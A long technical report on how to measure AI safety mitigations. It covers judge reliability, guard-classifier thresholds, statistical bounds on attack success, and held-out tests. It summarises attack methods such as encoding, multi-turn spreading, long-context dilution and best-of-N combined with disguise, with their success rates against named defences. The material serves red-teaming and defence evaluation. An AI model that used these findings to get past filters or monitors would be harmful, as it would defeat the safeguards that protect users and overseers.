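Judge models sometimes flag harmless answers, which makes a mitigation look worse, and sometimes miss harmful ones, which makes it look better. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job found 97% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

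If people check a sample of answers, the tester can correct for both mistakes:

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. To estimate recall, people have to read some answers that the judge marked as harmless.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced sample of these, four other judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. In one comparison, an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt had the highest measured success rate. After correction for precision, it had the lowest, because its many attempts had given the judge many chances to make a mistake. These results apply only to answers that the first judge had flagged. People read none of the answers it had marked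 as harmless, so the study can't show how many successful attacks that judge missed.

Fixed rules can miscount as well. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successful attacks with their main rules, which mostly checked particular parts of the reply, and 152 with broader rules that searched the whole reply. The broader rules also changed which model had the lowest attack success rate, from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.4. Some of the additional cases only repeated text the attacker had supplied, which broke the rules of the scenario but revealed nothing new.

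### One threshold for attacks and harmless requests

A guard classifier typically gives each message a score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose attackers achieve 35% of their goals against Filter A at a threshold of 0.5, where it blocks 4% of harmless questions. At 0.8, they achieve 60% and it blocks 0.5%. Neither setting meets the claim that attackers achieve at most 40% of their goals and the filter blocks at most 1% of harmless questions. A developer who tested attacks at 0.5 and harmless questions at 0.8 could still report that the filter met both limits.

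Mismatches of this kind are hard to rule out from published records. In a public competition that Jain and colleagues ran on their benchmark, the median team's defence passed 96.6% of ordinary tasks at the first attempt, but the records don't show whether each team used the same version of its defence in the security test.

The developer also has to choose the threshold on one set of messages and report results on another. Suppose a developer tests ten combinations of filter and threshold on the same 59 attacks, and each combination has a true miss rate of 5%. Any one combination has about a 5% chance of stopping all 59. If the ten make unrelated mistakes, there is a 39% chance that at least one stops them all, and the developer will naturally pick that one. Real versions of a filter make similar mistakes, which reduces that chance, but the reported result is still biased in the developer's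 favour. Testing the chosen combination on a fresh set of attacks removes this bias.

### What zero successes can support

The calculation that gave a limit of 5% after 59 failures works for any number of independent attempts. After n attempts without success, the 95% upper limit is the value of p, the chance of success per attempt, for which:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers who make 300 independent attempts without success can support an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios count as independent, that supports a limit of about 2.3%.

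Testing a very low limit takes many attempts. If an attack succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, a test of that size still has a 37% chance of producing no success. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%.

The limit also depends on the judge's recall, r, and becomes about 3/(n × r). After 300 clean attempts, the limit is 1.5% if the judge finds 65% of harmful answers, but 17% if it finds only 6%.

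Attempts in a red-team test are rarely independent, because testers reuse what works. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that attacks similar to an earlier winner succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than others. Similar attacks tend to fail together as well, so 300 failures with a few templates are weaker evidence than 300 failures with unrelated attacks. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

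effective number of attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between attempts that share a template. With 12 templates, 25 attempts at each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur describes this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the correlation is substantial.

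When an attacker revises each prompt after reading the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial. Filter A's claim allows 20 attempts per goal, so testers who try 15 goals make 300 attempts but run only 15 trials. Even if no attempt succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 18% of goals, rather than the 1% that 300 separate trials would give.

Published counts can therefore mislead. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined test results from several AI developers and found that the counts of tasks and attempts couldn't be treated directly as independent trials. Anthropic, for example, had counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times. A reported 0% without the number of trials doesn't support any upper limit on the true rate, and it may have been rounded down from a few successes.

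The limit also applies only to attackers like those in the test. By the 3/n rule, 6,000 independent failed attacks would put the success rate below 0.05%. But Willison (2026), discussing 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts, warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real rates can rise more slowly because some goals are harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on one goal in ten and never on the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has achieved only about 10% of the goals.

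Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure improves with every round. The table compares measured rates with those expected from the single-attempt rate if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6, which was using a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards. The other figures come from CAISI and from Jain and colleagues.

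| Test | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Three models, attacker learns each round | 0.3% | 15 | 4.7% | 11.4% |

The simple formula overestimated the first four results and underestimated the last by more than half. Testers should therefore measure success at the full budget whenever they can.

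When they can't, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better prediction. They give each goal its own chance of success and describe the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. After n attempts at each goal, the tester estimates the rate for a larger number, N:

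rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from the results so far. A smaller α means more goals are nearly impossible, so the rate rises more slowly. If attackers achieve 60% of goals in 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts they will achieve 80% in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks on two models. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The usual method, which extrapolates each goal's observed rate separately, was off by 12 points on average. It tended to underestimate the rate because it treats a goal as impossible if all 100 attempts failed. Both methods assume that attempts at the same goal are independent, so they suit an attacker who keeps trying variations but not one who learns from the model's replies.

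The number of attempts can also change which attack is strongest. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request succeeded less often on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to attack. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A tester who compared only single-attempt success rates would have picked the weaker attack for a claim that allows 20 attempts.

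## Testing outside the boundary with data the mitigation has not seen

Tests inside the boundary measure a filter against attacks its developer planned for. Attackers will also use methods and seek kinds of harm that the developer never considered, and nobody can collect examples of these in advance. Testers can imitate this situation by withholding part of the data, training the filter on the rest, and testing it on the withheld part. They can also write new test prompts after training.

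### Why a random split stays inside

Developers often shuffle their collection of prompts, train on 90% of it and test on the other 10%. Suppose a developer has 1,000 jailbreaks built from 50 templates, with 20 different requests inserted into each. After a random split, each of the 100 test prompts shares its template with about 17 prompts in the training data. A filter that had memorised the templates and learned nothing about harm could catch nearly all of them. If the developer instead sets aside every prompt built from five of the templates, the test set still has 100 prompts, but the filter has not trained on any of those five templates.

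In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) measured the difference with 5,441 synthetic prompts and a small language model trained to detect prompt injection. With a random split, the detector classified every test prompt correctly, but about 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training (encoded instructions, instructions split into parts, and instructions in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt in that test an attack would have been 66% accurate.

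A shared source can make a test easier even when no prompt appears twice. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes its 200 test prompts as held out, but the 100 jailbreaks among them came from the same public collection as the jailbreaks in the training data. Akhi's results on a public set of human-written prompts show that the effect can be large. A classifier that the company deepset had trained on one part of the set caught 98% of the 60 injections in the other part. Two classifiers from Protect AI caught 42% and 37%, and Akhi's own caught 22%.

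### How to withhold data

A developer can build an outside test from existing data in five steps:

1. Sort the prompts into groups by source, harm topic or attack family.
2. Remove prompts that appear in more than one group, including near-copies.
3. Leave out one group, train a new copy of the filter on the rest, and set its blocking threshold without using the group left out.
4. Test that copy on the group left out and on harmless prompts that resemble it.
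5. Repeat this for every group and publish each result, including the worst.

The second step matters because datasets with different names can overlap. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) compared the words in three public datasets, leaving out very common words. About 10% of the test prompts in one dataset, AEGIS 2.0, were worded almost identically to a training prompt in another, WildGuardMix. A developer who trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS 2.0 could easily have assumed that all the test prompts were new.

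This method tests copies of the filter rather than the version customers receive, which is normally trained on every attack family. Suppose the developer of Filter A trains a copy on impersonation attacks alone and tests it on persuasion attacks. Persuasion is outside the copy's training data, although Filter A's claim covers it. The result estimates how well Filter A would handle a family that nobody has collected yet, provided that this family differs from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other.

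Withholding prompts also keeps them out of the developer's own training only. If the filter is built on a general language model, that model may already have been trained on those prompts from the internet.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the method to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests, company emails and everyday questions. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four language models, leaving out one dataset in each round. There were 17 rounds because Fomin merged two datasets of attempts to extract a password, which used the same set-up.

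The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two malicious prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The malicious prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

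Fomin compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, in which the tester shuffles all the prompts into five parts and tests on each part in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The classifier therefore misranked about 4 pairs in 1,000 in the first test and 88 in 1,000 in the second. Across the four models, cross-validation overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

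Six of the datasets came with official test sets. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on those sets after it trained on other prompts from the same dataset, and its accuracy when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
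| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Company emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

For the Enron emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. A company that used such a classifier to check its email could therefore find that it blocks about one in six ordinary messages, when the company would have expected fewer than one in 100 based on the official test.

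Part of the problem may be that classifiers learn to recognise the dataset instead of the harm. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the source. A separate classifier, trained only to identify which dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also examined individual features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that a classifier can weigh as evidence. For each feature, Fomin calculated how much of its weight survived in the worst case:

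retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out / weight with all datasets included)

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, because such a feature's value as evidence depended heavily on one dataset. Of the 50 most influential features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The 0.5 cut-off is a choice, and other reasonable values would put the share on Llama between 14% and 56%.

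These features don't fully explain the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim they cause it. Removing the 14 shortcuts on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on particular datasets also failed to close the gap.

The result also depends on which datasets are left out of training together. Two of the datasets consisted of plain harmful requests. The classifier got 71.1% of these requests right when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when Fomin left out both. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category changed the result by about one point. Developers should try more than one way of grouping the data, because a similar dataset left in training can hide a weakness.

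AUC is also a poor measure of what a filter will block at the threshold its developer has chosen. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called MTK on twelve families of jailbreak. Against one family on Llama-2, its AUC was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. The attacks' scores were bunched just below that threshold, so a slightly lower one would have caught them all, while raising the measured false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. For each group left out, developers should therefore report the share of attacks caught at the product's threshold.

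Tests outside the boundary need to include harmless prompts too. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to block 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions. On harmless messages from real chatbot users, the same threshold blocked 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model.

### Leaving out an attack family or a harm topic

Filters sometimes catch most attacks from one unfamiliar family but miss most from another. Akhi's detector caught every attack from the families in its training data. It had not been trained on split or encoded instructions, and it caught 88% of the split ones but only 18% of the encoded ones.

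One of the Protect AI classifiers caught all 300 encoded attacks in the same test, but in a separate test it also flagged 44 of 50 harmless encoded prompts. It may have treated encoding itself as a sign of attack. Testers need harmless encoded prompts to tell whether a classifier is doing this or recognising harmful instructions in encoded text.

Some detectors have generalized almost perfectly. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. Its developers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks, with no false positives. But all four families have the same goal, so they probably have more in common than impersonation and encoding do.

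Islam and Surdeanu withheld harm topics instead of attack methods. They trained a small guard classifier on WildGuardMix, which labels prompts by topic, and then trained another without any examples of four randomly chosen topics. Their measure, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Topic | In training | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
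| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier did about as well on three of the topics without having trained on them. The exception was copyright, where an F1 of 62.2 could mean that it caught as few as 45% of the requests, if it raised no false alarms. Copyright was likely harder because requests about violence or fraud resemble other harmful requests in the training data, whereas someone asking for the full text of a novel sounds like an ordinary reader.

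In this test, the withheld prompts still came from the same dataset as the rest. The same type of classifier did less well on other datasets. After training on WildGuardMix, it had an F1 score of 82.1 on AEGIS 2.0 and 55.3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot messages. Versions trained on those two datasets scored 86.6 and 68.7 on them. The unfamiliar source lowered the score by 4.5 points on AEGIS 2.0 and 13.4 on ToxicChat. The rest of the gap between 82.1 and 55.3 has other causes. For example, fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms for each unsafe prompt caught, which lowers F1.

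Developers can also withhold some versions of an attack from training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well guard classifiers could stop six jailbreak strategies after seeing one successful example of each. They had a language model generate roughly 1,000 imitations per strategy and trained the classifiers on them. They then tested the classifiers on new requests that used the same strategies, and separately on altered versions of those strategies, such as an encoding attack with a different code.

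Averaged over three models, the training cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the familiar versions and 93.6% for the altered ones. Of every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded before, roughly 4 still succeeded in the familiar test and 64 in the altered one. Separate figures also helped in choosing between defences, because filtering by text patterns worked well on the familiar versions but lost far more of its effect on the altered ones than the trained classifier did. The altered versions were still similar to the originals, so this was a milder test than leaving out a whole family of attacks.

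### Writing new prompts after training

Withholding a group of data requires access to the training data and enough computing power to train a new copy of the model for each group. Fomin's simple classifiers took minutes to train, but retraining a large model many times could be too expensive. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the computing power, so they have to write new prompts.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

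These drops partly reflect the different mix of prompts in the two sets. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A classifier that lets almost everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy will fall on the new set even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both.

Young's totals are detailed enough to roughly recalculate the results for harmful prompts alone. The table gives ranges because we don't know how many of the ten harmless new prompts each classifier got right.

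| Classifier | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains very large. LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported loss of 26 points almost disappears, since it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B shows no clear loss either. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, so a small gap between results inside and outside the boundary doesn't make a filter good. On the new prompts, Granite-Guardian still caught more than Qwen3Guard.

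The reason for Qwen3Guard's drop is harder to establish. Its developers may have trained it on the public prompts, many of which had been online since 2023. But the new prompts also differ in style. Most of the public harmful prompts are openly harmful or use well-known jailbreaks, while many of the new ones present the request as academic research or a company security check. Young acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove the classifiers were trained on the test data, and that the new prompts may favour styles expected to succeed.

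Some of the new prompts are also debatable as attacks. One of Young's examples asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and a classifier that allows this question hasn't obviously failed. The set has only 145 prompts, for which Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, and several categories contain only ten.

A tester could separate the two explanations by writing some new prompts in the style of the public ones. If a filter catches these but misses new prompts in a different style, the change in style is probably the reason. If it misses both, it may have memorised the public prompts. The tester should also use the same proportion of harmless prompts in each set, or report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately.

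### When an outside test goes stale

One objection is that an outside test works only once. After developers see which prompts got through, they can train on them. If they do, repeating the test will measure performance inside the boundary, even if it is still called an outside test.

In Akhi's experiment, adding only 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test made up of the remaining attacks of those types and harmless prompts. Neither a larger model nor more training data of the old kinds helped as much. The improvement was partly genuine, because the detector also caught every attack in another test with codes and phrasings that differed from those in the 24 examples.

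However, the detector had also learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of harm. In a test with new kinds of encoding, the share of harmless encoded prompts it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Neither the training data nor the test set that produced the 96.5% figure contained harmless prompts in that form, so a developer who relied on that figure would have missed the problem.

Fixing one weakness can also make others worse. MTK classifies each prompt by comparing it with 1,600 examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these with examples of a jailbreak family it had missed on Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the target family too, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Developers who train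 on data from an outside test therefore need to repeat their other tests.

A test is outside the boundary only for a particular version of the filter. When developers add a family to the training data, they need to find other material for the next outside test. The original result still describes the version that the tester examined, and training on the failures may well improve the filter.

Testers can delay the problem by keeping the prompts private and giving the developer only the scores, but then outsiders can't check whether the prompts are fair. Readers can question Young's disinformation example only because Young published it. An independent reviewer could inspect a private set instead. Prompts are also hard to keep private, because a company can record those a tester sends to its online service. Even with only the scores, a developer can learn something about the test by submitting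 many versions and keeping the one that scores best.

Another answer is to replace the prompts regularly. Young points to LiveBench, a general test of language models that adds questions from recent sources every month. However, a new set may be harder or easier than the last one. Suppose version 1 of a filter blocks 60% of the attacks in the spring set and 45% of those in the autumn set, and version 2 blocks 65% of the autumn set. Version 2 is 20 points better on the same attacks, but comparing version 1's spring score with version 2's autumn score would show an improvement of only 5 points. Testers should therefore run the old version on the new set too.

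Every published result should also include the dates when the testers wrote the prompts, when the developer or the public could first see them, and when the developer last trained the filter. Without these dates, readers can't tell whether the developer could have trained the filter on the test prompts. The dates matter most for public collections. More than a third of Young's public prompts were jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023. They are a doubtful outside test for a filter trained in 2025, because its training data may include them.

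## Testing outside the boundary by changing the attack or the setting

Withholding data from training shows how well a filter handles prompts it wasn't trained on, but testers can withhold only data that has already been collected. They can find other weaknesses by identifying what must be true for a mitigation to work, then testing the mitigation when that condition doesn't hold. For example, they can send a photograph to a system whose filter checks only typed text.

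### Reversing one assumption at a time

A tester can work through a mitigation in five steps:

1. List everything that must be true for it to work, including what its developers never wrote down.
2. Reverse one assumption and keep everything else as it was in the inside test.
3. Predict what the results will look like if the mitigation depends on that assumption, and what they will look like if it doesn't.
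4. Save the predictions, with a date, before running anything.
5. Run the test with and without the mitigation, more than once.

The predictions matter because an attack success rate doesn't show why a mitigation failed. Suppose Filter A misses harmful requests in long messages. If harmless text is diluting the harmful part, the filter's suspicion scores should fall steadily as the tester adds more harmless text. If the scores drop suddenly at one length, the software may be cutting off the end of the message, which is much easier to fix.

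| Filter A relies on this | Test that reverses it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The filter can read the request | Encoded requests | Harmful and harmless encoded requests get similar scores |
| Harmful text fills much of the message | The same request inside a long document | Scores fall as the document grows |
| A single message reveals the purpose | The same request spread over many turns | Every message scores low, but the replies add up to real help |
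| The chatbot can only write | A chatbot that can also use tools | Harmful actions without any text that the filter would block |

### An audit of six defences

Pratap and colleagues used much the same method in their August 2026 audit. For each of six defences, they identified its main assumption, considered whether an ordinary-sounding jailbreak could satisfy it, and fixed a prediction before looking at the data. Nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average across six open models.

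| Defence | Assumption | Predicted sign of failure | Average success rate and other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | No improvement over the undefended model | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack sits at the end of the prompt | Deleting more text makes no difference | 13.2% at all three depths |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hiding some words and having the model fill the gaps removes the attack | The model rebuilds the attack | 10.7% |
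| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | No improvement over the undefended model | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks read like nonsense | Almost no detections | 11.5%; no detections |
| Sequential monitor | Harmful turns push up a running score | Few alarms, or late ones | 42.1%; alarms in 12.1% of successful jailbreaks |

The monitor's 42.1% comes from four-turn conversations, so it isn't comparable with the other rates.

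The prediction for Erase-and-Check was precise, and the result matched it exactly. For Self-Denoised Smoothing, Pratap and colleagues predicted that results would follow each model's own behaviour, with some added noise. This was too loose to be a real test, because almost any result would have fitted it. With this defence, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on the Granite model and rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. The improvement on Granite was too large to dismiss as chance.

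Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make a model less safe, because attacks succeeded more often in 11 of the 30 single-turn combinations of model and defence than against the same model with no defence. Five of those 11 involve Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, which can only block messages and so can't make a model more willing to answer. On DeepSeek-r1, for example, the attack success rate was 0% with no defence and 11% with Erase-and-Check. Differences between runs are a likelier explanation for these increases.

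The largest increase, from 24% to 38% on Phi-4, is harder to judge. SmoothLLM alters the prompt, so it could have caused the increase. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but 30 comparisons can be expected to produce one or two results that unusual. Repeating the runs would have shown whether the increase was due to chance.

The monitor's failure also needs qualification. Its designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, but they did not specify how to combine the evidence from each turn, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard rule. They also counted 523 alarms as false because no jailbreak succeeded in those conversations, but some of these alarms may have correctly flagged attacks that failed.

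A test that reverses an assumption can still fall inside the boundary. The monitor's designers built it for attacks spread over several turns, so its failure falls within its intended coverage. The perplexity filter's failure on prompts written by people is outside the boundary, because its designers had warned about it.

Testers can check some assumptions by calculation. Several of these defences, like SmoothLLM, rely on a majority vote over altered copies of a prompt. To guarantee the result with 95% confidence, the developer has to show that more than half of all possible copies would be safe. If all n copies in the vote are safe, the lower limit on that share is 0.025^(1/n). This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a defence that uses five can never support the guarantee, whatever the attack.

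### Two covered techniques used together

A developer may test a filter against impersonation and persuasion separately but never try a prompt that uses both. Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since twelve techniques make 132 ordered pairs.

Most pairs of jailbreak techniques probably add little to the stronger technique. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choio and colleagues (2026) tested all 132 pairs on three older models with 520 harmful requests. Depending on the model, only 5–14% of pairs worked better than both of their techniques alone, and no pair did so on all three models. Many others looked stronger only when compared with their weaker technique. Fictional framing alone succeeded on 47–70% of requests, so adding it to a weak technique raised the success rate, but the pair usually did worse than fictional framing alone. Testers should therefore compare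 a pair with its stronger technique.

Those models had no added defences, and the attacks didn't adapt. Combining attacks can matter far more when a defence stops each one separately. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) studied SAGE, a defence that tells a model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering it. SAGE's developers had reported an average defence success rate of 99%. The study combined two published attack techniques. One disguises the request, and the other, called best-of-N, makes up to N attempts and needs only one to succeed. The table shows the results against SAGE. The first column of results gives the success rate per attempt, and the rest of the results are the share of 100 harmful goals achieved.

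| Model | Disguise, one attempt | Ordinary best-of-N, 100 attempts | Combination, 100 attempts | Combination, counting only usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

The last column better indicates real harm, because many answers counted as successes were vague. The single success on Gemma is not enough to distinguish its success rate from zero.

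Zhang and colleagues stress that the combination achieved 9 to 68 times the sum of its parts. Much of that increase comes from giving the disguise 100 attempts instead of one. If every attempt on Llama had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would achieve 99% of goals. The same calculation gives about 83% for Qwen and 20% for Gemma, more than the combination achieved on either. A developer who knew the single-attempt rates could therefore have seen the danger. But repetition alone wasn't enough, because 100 attempts at the undisguised request achieved only 7 of the 100 goals on Llama.

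LlamaGuard-3-8B, a separate guard classifier, was more vulnerable when the attacker varied the wording than when the attacker only repeated the prompt. When the attacker sent the same disguised prompt 100 times, 13 goals succeeded on Llama. When the attacker also varied the wording between attempts, 57 succeeded. Against SAGE, varying the wording only raised the number of successful goals from 67 to 74.

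SAGE has the model give its safety verdict and its answer in one reply, so every attempt can produce a new verdict. When the researchers removed the randomness from Llama's replies, the number of goals achieved against SAGE fell from 59 to 16 in a repeat of the experiment. With no defence, it fell only from 96 to 83. They recommend a separate safety check whose verdict doesn't vary, but they didn't measure what this would cost or how many harmless requests it would block.

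They make four proposals for papers about defences:

- State which combinations of attacks the success rate covers, as well as which attacks.
- Report the share of goals achieved within a budget alongside the rate per attempt. On Gemma, SAGE stopped 99.8% of attempts and LlamaGuard 95.6%, yet SAGE lost 12 goals and LlamaGuard 10.
- If a defence tidies up prompts so that many variations become one, measure how often it does. The researchers' own version never did.
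- Report how many of the repeated attempts produced different replies.

The fourth proposal comes from a mistake in an early version of the paper's own experiment. The prompt was fixed and the model's settings left almost no randomness, so 100 attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. Reading the replies one by one would not have revealed this.

### Longer inputs, more turns and other languages

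Changing the setting can defeat a mitigation even when the attacker uses no new technique. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on fairly short inputs, then tested the probes on harmful requests placed in very long collections of computer code.

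| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over the input | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over any short passage | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

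The five probes perform similarly on short attacks. The first two average over the whole input, so a short harmful request surrounded by code barely changes the score. The fourth, which the researchers selected for further work, averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. It did nearly as well as training on long inputs, which was 22 times as expensive. The last probe caught every long attack but would be useless to programmers, because it also flagged 44% of long harmless inputs.

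Solving the length problem helped much less with other changes. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 36% for the attention probe. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% and the attention probe missed 43%.

More turns can also change which model looks safest. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, four undefended models refused all 100 single-turn attacks. When the attacks were spread over four turns, with the monitor running, their success rates against those models ranged from 5% for OLMo to 76% for DeepSeek-r1. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical AI safety, two models showed no statistically significant difference at the start, but the gap between them grew to 19-fold under sustained pressure from the same attacker.

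A longer conversation usually gives the attacker more chances and more context. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. Testers can separate the two effects by comparing one conversation of ten turns with ten separate conversations of one turn each. If the long conversation succeeds more often, the number of messages alone doesn't explain the difference.

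The type of mistake matters too. In *MultiTurnPSB*, a classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 48.5% over several turns, but it mostly put harmful messages in the wrong harmful category rather than missing them. Its safety tags still cut the rate of unsafe answers at the fourth turn by 52 percentage points.

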